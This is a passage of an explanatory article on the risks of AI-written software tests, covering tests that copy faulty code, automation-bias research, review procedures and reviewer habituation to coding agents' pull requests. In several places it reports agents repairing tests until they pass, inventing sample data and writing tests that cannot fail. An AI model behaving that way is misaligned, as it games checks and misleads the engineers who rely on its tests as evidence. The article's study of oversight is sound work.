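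Wrong expected results seem to matter more than the choice of inputs. In many cases, tests written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less often than the other tests, yet detected more faults. Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explained the difference. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that the assertions were better, but did not check them directly.

Despite its title, the paper compared tests written by a model that could see the code with tests written by one that could not. The order of the work mattered only because it affected whether the model could see the code. A team can therefore write tests after the code and still get the benefit, as long as the session that writes them has no access to the code. Writing the tests first is a simple way to guarantee this.

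Even the better workflow missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked hard ones. They also repeated the MBPP experiment with deliberately vague descriptions, which still gave better results than the code. That result probably depends on the tasks. A model can guess what a basic exercise requires from a vague description, but even a very capable model can't guess that this shop's threshold is 500 euros.

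### Whether people notice

An engineer who reads the test at 500 euros could still catch the mistake. Experiments on how well people judge generated assertions go back more than a decade, and the results aren't encouraging.

*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) studied whether people can tell correct program invariants from incorrect ones. An invariant is a rule that should always hold, such as "the balance never drops below zero". The invariants in the study were proposed by Daikon, a tool that observes programs as they run. *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017) reports that users struggled with the task. It also describes a study in which crowd workers found faults in test assertions but got several of the harder cases wrong.

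*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment that led to a similar conclusion. Its 86 participants judged postconditions, which are statements about what must be true when a function finishes. Each function came with a correct or incorrect postcondition and one of five variants of its comment, and participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 5.

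Invariants and postconditions are general statements, so a reader must think through every case one covers to judge it. The assertion that a refund of 500 euros needs no approval covers a single case, and someone who knows the rule can judge it in seconds. Engineers may therefore do better with ordinary unit tests than these participants did. They lose this advantage if they check the test against the code instead of the rule, because the test and the code agree.

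Engineers also get less warning of a fault copied from the code than of other mistakes in a test, because a test that expects the faulty result passes. When Zhao and colleagues had models write tests from faulty methods, about 16% of the tests failed on both the faulty and the corrected version. Most of these failures came from wrong guesses that show up at the first run, and they were about four times as common as tests that confirmed the bug. Most of the corrections students made in the study by Ardic and colleagues were to wrong expected results, but the students were testing methods from an established software library, where a wrong expectation would normally make a test fail. An engineer who has just fixed a dozen failing tests may well feel that the passing ones have been checked too.

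TiCoder, a research tool for code generation, uses the fact that examples are easier to judge than rules. According to Liang and colleagues, it prompts users for feedback on tests to clarify what they want while the model is still producing the code. In the shop, an agent that worked this way might prompt the engineer to decide whether a refund of exactly 500 euros should wait for a manager. The engineer would answer from the rule, since there would be no finished program to agree with yet. This helps only if the agent raises the 500-euro case and the person answering knows the rule or looks it up.

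### What carries over to current agents

The three studies of generated tests used small or older models and prompts the researchers had prepared, and one used short exercises. A current agent can search the project for the refund rule, read the ticket and notice that the comparison contradicts both, so it may find many faults that these models missed. Charoosaei and colleagues accept that stronger models may detect more faults, but suspect that models better at following instructions could also be more thorough about making tests pass.

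The lack of information affects any model. If only the finance department knows the refund rule, the code is the best description the agent has, and a stronger model will copy it more accurately. The pressure to end with passing tests also affects any model, because most of these products run and repair tests until they pass. Zhao and colleagues let models revise failing tests for three rounds. With the faulty code in the prompt, the average number of bug-confirming tests grew by about 32 and the number of bug-exposing tests by 18. With only the docstring, the increases were 18 and 36. Repair rounds therefore help more when the prompt leaves out the code being tested.

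We don't yet know how much seeing the code weakens the tests that current agents write. A team can roughly estimate this for its own agent by planting the `>` fault in a copy of the project and asking the agent for tests.

### Taking expected results from the requirement

The safest time to decide an expected result is before anyone has looked at the code. For the refund rule this takes a few minutes, and the engineer can write the answers next to the test ideas from the previous step:

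| Case | Expected result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of 499.99 euros | No approval | Refund rule, "500 euros or more" |
| Refund of 500 euros | Approval | Refund rule, "500 euros or more" |
| Goods for 490 euros plus 15 euros shipping | Open | The rule does not define the amount. Ask finance. |
| Refund of minus 5 euros | No approval | Current output, unconfirmed |

The right column, which lists the source of each value, is the most important. An agent can fill in the middle column for any case, and its results all look equally certain. Requiring a source for each value makes the ones that came from the code easier to spot. An agent can propose sources too, but the engineer should open the document and find the sentence, because an agent can also write a convincing reason for a value it took from the code.

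If an agent will write the tests, the engineer should withhold the implementation where possible. The engineer can start a fresh session in a folder that contains the requirement and the function's name and parameters, but not its body. Zhao and colleagues kept the surrounding class in the prompt, including its fields and constructors, so that the models could write tests that compile. The engineer should skim this surrounding code first, since another method may repeat the same faulty comparison. The agent also needs a description of the function to work from in place of the code. When Zhao and colleagues gave models neither the method nor a description, only 57% of the tests passed on either version of the program, compared with 81% of tests written from a docstring.

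Withholding the code is harder when the agent works inside the project and can open files on its own. In that case, the engineer can supply the table as fixed input, tell the agent not to change the expected results, and compare the finished assertions with the table. If a test fails when run against the code, a person should review the failure as a possible fault. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report such failures instead of repairing them.

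Requirements alone do not guarantee good expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models detected more faults when they derived expected results from a written specification, but not enough to make the tests reliable, and concluded that people must validate them. Models may be poor at this validation, since *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that language models were better at generating expected results than at classifying them as right or wrong. Today's models may have narrowed that gap, but a second model that sees only the code has no better information about the correct result than the first.

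Whoever owns the rule needs to settle the open case in the table. Suppose a customer returns goods worth 490 euros and gets 15 euros of shipping back. The programmer may have assumed that only the goods count, and an agent may read the rule the same way. The code and the test would then agree, but both could be wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues warn that an ambiguous description can cause the same misreading in both. The engineer should ask the finance department about this specific refund, since a general question such as "Is the rule clear?" will usually get a yes. The engineer should then record the answer in the requirement as well as in the test, so that the next agent can find it.

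Few teams will do this for every value in a large suite. They can reserve it for results that depend on a rule someone chose, such as a price, a limit or a permission, and skip it where the correct result is obvious, as with a function that reverses a string.

### Tests that record current behaviour

Sometimes it is right to copy the expected result from the code. If the shop moves its refund code to a new payment system and wants every refund to be treated as before, the tests should check whether the move changes anything, so their expected results should come from the old program. Engineers often call these characterization tests. They are also useful for old code that nobody can explain but whose behavior customers may depend on.

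Agents are well suited to this job. They can run the old code on hundreds of amounts and record the outputs faster and more accurately than a person. At 500 euros, the recorded result will be that no approval is needed. Changing it to the correct value would make the test fail before the move had even begun, so the engineer should leave it alone and say what it is:

```
def test_records_current_result_at_500():
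    # Copied from the old code. The refund rule requires True.
    assert needs_approval(500) == False
```

When a developer later corrects the comparison, this test will fail, and the developer will know from its name and comment that the old value can be discarded. Without the name and comment, it would be identical to the original test, which confirmed the fault.

Someone had to compare the recorded value with the rule to write that comment. It's worth making this comparison for the important cases before the move, since a faithful copy of the old system includes its faults. The team should also keep these tests in a separate folder and decide when to delete them. A failure in one of these tests means that something has changed, possibly for the better, while a failure in a test based on the refund rule means that the shop may be breaking its own rule.

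## Judging a single generated test

Even a careful table of expected results covers only the cases someone wrote down. The agent will add tests of its own, often with a comment explaining each one, and the engineer has to decide which to keep. Psychologists have studied similar decisions in aircraft cockpits.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in simulated flights, use the term automation bias for errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and processing information. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it more broadly as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The narrower definition is more useful for test review because it includes a cause that a team can address.

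In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides these errors into two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice from an automated system without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An engineer who accepts a test that expects no approval at 500 euros makes a commission error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. The split refund that nobody tested is an omission in the suite as a whole, but a single test can also leave something out. Suppose a test of a 600-euro refund checks that the shop asks a manager for approval, but doesn't check that the money stays in the account until the manager answers. Every line of the test is correct, so an engineer who looks only at its assertions will approve it, and the shop could pay out too early without any test failing.

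Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, an engineer might merge the agent's refund tests without opening them because last month's were fine. Complacency overlaps with automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, distinguishes a weak form, which it likens to complacency, from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a cue without consulting contrary evidence within easy reach, while in the strong form they know about the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway.

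In the refund case, an engineer with the weak form doesn't read the refund rule. An engineer with the strong form reads "500 euros or more", sees that the test expects no approval at 500, and concludes that the agent must have found an exception. Telling engineers to read the requirement helps only with the weak form.

Confirmation bias doesn't require automation. A programmer who is sure that `amount > 500` is right may take a passing test at 500 euros as proof, even if a colleague wrote the test.

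Trust in an agent can also be justified. An engineer who has compared dozens of the agent's date-formatting tests with the relevant standard and found no mistakes can reasonably accept the next one after a quick look. That record is little evidence that the agent's refund tests are correct, since their expected results depend on a rule that only this shop has.

### A flight simulation with an imperfect aid

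Skitka's first experiment measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right, so they could check any instruction elsewhere on the same screen.

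| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed almost two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though on average they underestimated its reliability. Their average estimate was about 82%, but the aid was actually 94% reliable both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions.

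The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and Skitka tried several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Students who were told that they *must* verify each instruction did not make significantly fewer errors either. The only remedy that worked was teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Students who received this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events.

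These percentages probably do not carry over to test review. The students had about ten seconds to react to a gauge, were busy with the joystick, and took part for course credit. An engineer can take longer over a test and may have to answer for the result, which should mean fewer errors. However, the students could check an instruction at a glance against gauges they knew to be right, which is easier than finding and interpreting the refund rule. They could also see a gauge in the red zone when the aid failed to report it, but an engineer can't see a test that the agent never wrote.

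*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites a finding that code reviewers with AI assistance report more minor issues but no additional serious defects. The paper suggests that automated support can draw attention to the easier problems. Reviewers of generated tests may well behave the same way, but the finding concerns code changes in general.

### Whether an explanation helps

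An agent's explanation of a test may not help an engineer notice that the test is bad. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do too little to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They expect more benefit from getting users to engage with the advice and verify it themselves.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

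They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

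The routes exposed every mistake because the researchers had designed them that way, and a language model's account of its own test comes with no such guarantee. Engineers can, however, ask for explanations in a form that makes mistakes easier to spot. "Verifies the approval boundary in line with business rules" leaves all the checking to the reader. It would be more useful for the agent to put the requirement next to the expected result:

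- Refund rule: "Refunds of 500 euros or more need a manager's approval."
- This test: a refund of 500 euros, no approval expected.

The engineer can see the contradiction in seconds, as long as the agent has quoted the rule accurately.

### What professionals made of test explanations

*Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) examined how software professionals rated AI-written explanations of boundary tests. Each explanation concerned a pair of similar inputs that a program treated differently, such as an email address it accepted and a nearly identical one it rejected. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations in at most 150 characters each, and the survey did not disclose that an AI had written them. The 27 participants, about half of them researchers, had a median of ten years' experience. They rated 20 explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness.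 Of all the ratings, 63.5% were 4 or 5, and 17% were 1 or 2.

One explanation falsely claimed that the year grew from three digits to four, when a date program had printed "0199-08-05" for one input and "0200-08-05" for the other. Some participants pointed out the mistake, and the explanation got low ratings overall, but its median correctness rating was 3 ("neither agree nor disagree"). So at least half of those who rated it did not mark it as incorrect, even though both dates were right above it. The participants had 80 ratings to give, so some may have been tired, and none had to decide whether to keep a test.

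Six participants also gave interviews. One said the explanations helped with domain-specific errors that were hard to understand from the inputs and outputs alone. Another warned that "you might focus only on what is explained to you", which would lead to omission errors. Participants wanted explanations to state what happens on each side of a boundary and to cite standards or requirements. Akbarova and colleagues listed both among seven requirements for explanation tools, along with stating the assumptions behind each explanation.

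An accurate explanation can still support a wrong test. The explanations in this study described how a program behaved, so an accurate explanation of the refund function would describe its faulty behavior. The engineer would still have to compare that behavior with the refund rule.

### The test design argument

Enoiu and Feldt (2026), in *Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation*, propose attaching a short argument to each test so that reviewers can inspect the reasoning behind it. The argument has five parts. The goal is the broader aim the test serves, and the reason is why this particular test is needed. The claim is what the test should demonstrate. The evidence is whatever a reviewer can inspect, such as a requirement or an execution log. The warrant is the principle by which the reason supports the claim.

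Their example comes from software that protects a nuclear reactor. The software sends a trip signal, which shuts the reactor down, when a reading leaves its safe range or certain faults occur. The first test sets the temperature reading to −56 with no fault signals and expects a trip. The second sets it to −54 with two fault signals active at once, and the example gives no expected output for this test.

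| Part | Low-temperature test | Fault-signal test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Check the requirement and find faults at the boundary | Explore how faults interact near the boundary |
| Reason | The lower threshold is critical to safety and needs a test at the boundary | Experience from a related project suggests that the logic may misbehave when several faults occur together |
| Claim | The controller trips when the temperature is below the threshold | The test explores whether the trip signal behaves correctly when several faults occur near the boundary |
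| Evidence | Requirement ID, specified input and output, execution logs | Defect history from the related project, lack of a specification for this combination, execution logs |

Without its argument, the fault-signal test might look like a random combination of inputs, and a reviewer might delete it. The reviewer can see from the argument that someone had a reason to try the combination, and that no requirement specifies what should happen. A passing result would therefore be weak evidence that the software meets its specification.

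The low-temperature test has stronger support, but a reviewer should still question the warrant. The test can show that the controller trips at −56, but concluding that it trips at every temperature below the threshold means assuming that it treats all those readings alike. The example doesn't give the threshold, so the reviewer would have to check the requirement to see whether −56 is right next to the limit. The team would also need a test just inside the safe range to show that the limit is in the right place.

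The template has no field for the warrant, where mistakes are easy to miss. A team could add a line beginning "this result supports the claim only if…", which the reviewer can try to refute.

Enoiu and Feldt also distinguish between the claim that software meets a requirement and the claim that a change has preserved its behaviour. A test that records the old result at 500 euros can support only the second claim.

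### A fluent argument for a wrong test

An agent can fill in the template for a wrong test as readily as for a right one. Here is what it might write for a test that expects no approval at 500 euros:

- Goal: confirm that the approval rule works at its limit.
- Reason: comparison errors often occur at boundaries, and refund limits protect the shop from losses.
- Claim: refunds up to and including 500 euros correctly go out without approval.
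- Evidence: the test passes, the suite covers both branches, and the function requires approval only for amounts above 500.

Each line sounds competent, and most of the content is true. An engineer can over-rely on this argument in three of the ways Enoiu lists. Claim overreliance here means accepting that 500-euro refunds should go out without approval, which contradicts the refund rule. A reader may miss the contradiction because "correctly" suggests that the claim was checked. Reason overreliance means taking the reason as support for the test as written. Boundary errors are common, but that is an equally good reason for a test that expects approval.

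Argument overreliance means accepting an agent's argument for a test because its parts fit together. In the shop example, all the evidence comes from the code, so the argument must rest on the unstated assumption that whatever the code does at 500 euros is what the shop wants. No reviewer would accept that assumption if the agent wrote it down. A reviewer can find such gaps by reversing the expected result and checking which lines of the argument would have to change. If none of the evidence comes from outside the program, the reviewer cannot use the argument to tell a correct result from a fault.

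Nobody has yet evaluated whether the template helps reviewers. Enoiu and Feldt describe it as conceptual, have not tried it on the output of different AI assistants, and caution that an argument may not be correct or useful. The template could also mislead reviewers, since four well-written fields may look more trustworthy than a bare assertion. For the same reason, agents should not get credit just for filling in every field.

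### Predicting the result before reading the explanation

The order in which an engineer reads these things may matter, because a finished proposal can anchor later judgement. The following order leaves the agent's reasoning until the end:

1. Read the test's setup and inputs, with the assertions and explanation hidden.
2. Write down what should happen and which requirement says so. Include effects beyond the returned value, such as whether money leaves the account.
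3. Reveal the assertions and compare them with the prediction.
4. If they differ, open the requirement before looking at the code or the explanation.
5. Read the claim and complete the sentence "this result supports the claim only if…".
6. Read the explanation, looking for facts that the prediction left out.

For the test at 500 euros, the engineer writes "approval, refund rule" and then finds that the test expects no approval. For the 600-euro refund, the engineer writes "the manager gets a request and no money leaves yet". The missing assertion is then easy to notice, which it wouldn't be for someone who only read the finished test. To keep the assertions hidden until then, the engineer can ask the agent to put expected values in a separate file and to use neutral test names, since a name like `test_refund_at_limit_needs_no_approval` reveals the expected result.

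Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions. They make people think before they can accept advice, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which such steps made people accept fewer wrong predictions. The steps also made people reject more correct predictions, and participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A team that introduces this review order can therefore expect complaints and some good tests to be rejected.

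None of these experiments tested this order on software tests. Skitka's "Verify" label shows that a forced step can fail, because people can ignore a label. A written prediction seems more promising because it can contradict the test, but it can also be wrong. An engineer who misremembers the rule as "more than 500 euros" will predict no approval, and the faulty test will appear to confirm the prediction. For results that depend on a rule, the engineer should therefore copy the sentence from the requirement instead of relying on memory.

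The procedure also takes time. At one minute per test, 12 refund tests take 12 minutes, but 300 tests take five hours, and few engineers would still be making real predictions by the end. The full procedure, like the table of expected results, is best reserved for rules where a mistake would do serious harm. For other rules, a short briefing on omission and commission errors is a quicker option, and in Skitka's experiment it helped more than an order to verify everything.

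## When reviewers stop checking

Predicting a test's result before reading its assertions helps only as long as engineers keep doing it. After a few weeks of good tests from the same agent, they may start to skim. This is habituation, a decline in scrutiny after repeatedly seeing outputs that seemed acceptable. However, an agent's record on similar tests can justify a lighter check.

Several conditions besides repetition might lead reviewers to check less. Nearly all the evidence comes from pull requests in general, and researchers rarely looked at the tests separately.

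### A run of acceptable outputs

The most direct evidence on habituation comes from *Habituation at the Gate*, in which Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same reviewers over time. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. The sample contained 11,429 reviews written over about seven months in 2025.

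Reviewers approved in 30.1% of early reviews and 36.8% of late ones. The rates are low because a reviewer on GitHub can also request changes or just comment. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in their late reviews, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. The table compares the least and most experienced groups.

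| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56).

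Several things besides habituation could explain these numbers. Agents might have submitted easier changes later, but the median size of their pull requests stayed flat. Reviewers might also have become more lenient towards everyone, so the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-authored pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests 30.7% of the time and humans' 37.8% of the time. By June the human figure had dropped to 29.1%, and the agents' figure was about ten percentage points higher. A general rise in leniency is therefore unlikely, although the comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't follow individual reviewers.

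The agents may also have improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience and date rise together for any one person, and half the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, so this comparison doesn't reliably separate the two.

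Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests habituation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely. But a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong also has nothing to write, which weakens their argument. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The study gives good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, but much weaker evidence that they became careless.

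Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for signs of habituation in the wording of 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often a comment named specific code, and whether it asked for something. None of the four declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Together, the two papers suggest that reviewers wrote fewer comments, but that the remaining ones were as long and specific as before. A team lead therefore could not tell from reading a few recent comments whether a reviewer was still paying attention.

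The researchers had more success with text embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings end up close together. Most reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. It reached an F1 score of 0.74, which combines the share of its "late" predictions that were right with the share of late examples it found. Labelling every example "late" would score 0.71. Yu and colleagues consider the method usable for monitoring, but the network was trained to recognise late comments, not careless ones. A reviewer who moves from the payment module to the search page will also start to write different comments. The method also wouldn't give early warning, because changes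 in approval tended to come before changes in wording.

A different set of GitHub data suggests the opposite trend. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-authored pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for human-authored pull requests. Both trends could be real, because these data measure whether anyone reviews a change, while the habituation data measure how the review turns out. The habituation data also end in July 2025, when the share without review was still high.

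### Volume

Agents can produce code and tests faster than people can read them. Agarwal and colleagues start from this point in their theory of how agents affect code review. They had language models label the relevant passages in a random sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then organized the results by hand into 26 concepts and 67 relationships. According to the theory, a higher review load makes people review less deeply, partly because they have less time and partly because they lose motivation. One practitioner wrote that an engineer who has to review 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint is "skimming, not reading".

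The researchers describe the theory as proposed but not validated. Its sources over-represent early adopters and people with something to sell, and a language model may have written some of the articles. The theory shows what many practitioners believe, which is a reasonable source of hypotheses.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, nearly half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Of the 239, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers about trust and evidence. Both papers describe the same recruitment, 261 responses, 22 exclusions and participant backgrounds. They almost certainly report one survey,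 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

None of these studies varied the workload and measured how many faults reviewers caught. Yu and colleagues found longer waiting times, which could reflect a growing backlog or a habit of leaving routine agent work until later. The evidence that volume reduces checking is widespread but indirect, and it concerns code in general. The problem may be worse with tests, because adding another one seems to have no downside. An engineer who would question sixty new lines in the refund function may not question sixty new refund tests, even when fifty of them repeat the same case with a different amount.

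### Passing checks and polished tests

Most projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the software and runs its tests whenever someone submits a change. Passing tests could make a reviewer feel that the work is done, but survey respondents say they resist this, at least for AI-authored changes. In the paper on trust, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For AI-authored changes, the most common answer was their own reasoning through the critical cases, at 55.2%. Only 23.8% named tests that cover the risky behaviour, compared with 41.0% for human-authored changes, and 15.0% said they trust AI output if the tests pass.

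Two thirds of respondents said they want CI or the tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-authored pull request. This is sensible for code, since there is little point in reading a change that doesn't build. For new tests, it delays review of some of the most informative cases. A test that correctly expects approval at 500 euros fails on the faulty refund function, so its pull request goes to the back of the queue. A wrong test that expects no approval passes, and helps produce the green tick that gets its pull request reviewed sooner.

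The evidence on how polished code affects review comes from practitioners' opinions. Agarwal and colleagues theorize that reviewers check clean, idiomatic code less deeply because they take tidiness as a sign of quality. One of their sources warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Other practitioners react to tidy code with suspicion and read every line, so polish may affect reviewers in opposite ways. Among the 158 survey respondents who found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

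A carefully named test with a tidy setup once suggested that a person had spent time on it. An agent can produce the same polish with little effort, so polish is now weaker evidence that someone spent time on a test. None of these studies measured how much this matters for tests.

### Complex changes and changes that seem harmless

Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether its label named a human or an AI as the source. Greater complexity made developers more likely to accept wrong revisions, while the label had no statistically supported effect.

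Some of those developers may have read the complex code with care and still missed the fault, so the result doesn't show that they stopped checking. Telling people to pay attention won't help those who already do. A test can be hard to judge in the same way. Suppose a refund test fills a database, replaces the payment and email services with stand-ins, and then checks one value. A reviewer may read thirty lines of setup and not notice that the stand-in payment service approves every refund. Asking the agent for a simpler test would probably help more than asking the reviewer to look again. Singh and colleagues studied revisions to code, however, so applying their finding to tests is an extension of it.

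Some changes, at the other extreme, seem too harmless to need much review. In the paper on review costs, Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents how likely they were to accept various changes, including changes to tests, without further explanation if CI had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
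| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructured code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Respondents were less willing to accept added tests from an AI than from a human, and the difference is too large to be chance. But half of them gave the same answer for both, and 61.5% would still probably accept the AI's tests as they are, three times the share for restructured code. Most reviewers treat added tests, like documentation and cleanup, as among the changes that need the least justification. They may still read a test they accept without asking for an explanation, so the figures don't show how many don't read the tests at all.

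This is partly reasonable, because a wrong test doesn't break the shop on the day someone merges it, whereas wrong code might. But "tests for existing behaviour" can record a fault as correct, which does harm later.

At least one respondent agreed and had "stopped glancing over" test additions. They now gave them maximum scrutiny, because agents invent sample data and write tests that cannot fail, even though coverage looks perfect.

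### Unclear ownership and agents as reviewers

The survey suggests that reviewers slow down when ownership of a change is visibly unclear. In the answers on trust that Rahman and colleagues report, 29.3% named unclear ownership among the main reasons to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one. The risk that each person assumes someone else has checked the change may be greater when ownership looks clear. If the pull request carries an engineer's name, the reviewer may assume that the engineer has read the tests, while the engineer relies on the review. No study here measured how often this happens.

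In GitHub records, Agarwal and colleagues found that the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests was the developer who had started the agent. In 21.5% of human-authored pull requests, only the author reviewed the change. Agents' work appears to get more independent review than human work if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer is independent of a refund test in the sense that the agent wrote it. But if the developer also wrote the prompt and mistakenly believes that the limit starts above 500 euros, the review will repeat the mistake.

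Another agent may already have reviewed the change. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev and found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by other agents, 10.1% only by humans, and 31.1% by both. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for the last group, but the counts in its table yield 31.1%.) Only about one in six of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review.

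This apparent lack of oversight is less alarming when compared with how the same projects treat human work. In projects with both kinds of pull request, humans took part in 30.1% of agent-authored ones and 30.8% of human-authored ones. Some maintainers also read a change and approve it without commenting, which the researchers had to count as no review.

When an agent wrote the change, 25.9% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% when a human wrote it. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the change carefully or instead of doing so, and a count of comments doesn't show which. A team that uses these counts as proof of human oversight should therefore separate instructions from judgements about the change.

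The study doesn't show that people check less *because* an agent has checked first. Busy projects may use review agents for everything, and in the shared projects agents alone also reviewed more than half of the human-authored pull requests that received any review. Neither study nor survey has established whether a second model's approval of tests makes people check them less carefully, which is a separate question from whether that model catches what the first one missed.

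### What reviewers say and what they do

Respondents to the survey reported being stricter with AI-authored changes than with human-authored ones. Of the 239 respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored changes less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for them. Rahman and colleagues also asked what respondents do when part of a change is probably right but they can't verify it in time. In that situation, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-authored change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored change.

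In the review records, by contrast, approvals of agents' work rose and comments fell. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than human ones, as the survey would suggest, but the order reversed in the following months. The two sources can be reconciled, because someone can truthfully report low initial trust and still relax after many acceptable changes. Consistent with this, survey respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, but the correlation is weak (−0.13) and only borderline significant.

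The survey's design probably widened the gap between stated and observed behaviour. Each question about human-authored changes appeared directly above the same question about AI-authored ones, which encourages respondents to contrast the two. When the author was an AI, the question on accepting added tests also asked specifically about further *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences in the table as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. People also tend to describe how they work at their best. A reviewer who says "I run the tests locally" may be thinking of last week's payment change rather than the forty small changes that came with it.

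The record of an approval doesn't show how long the reviewer spent reading or whether the change deserved approval. The reviewers in AIDev worked on public projects in 2025, so they may differ from the people who answered a questionnaire about AI.

Other studies of behaviour have mixed results. According to Rahman and colleagues, 37 students in an eye-tracking study by Huang and colleagues accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-generated. In the triage paper, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. Reviewers' own accounts of their strictness are therefore poor evidence that they read a particular test carefully, but the records don't support the claim that reviewers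 approve everything without checking either.

### When skipping a check is rational

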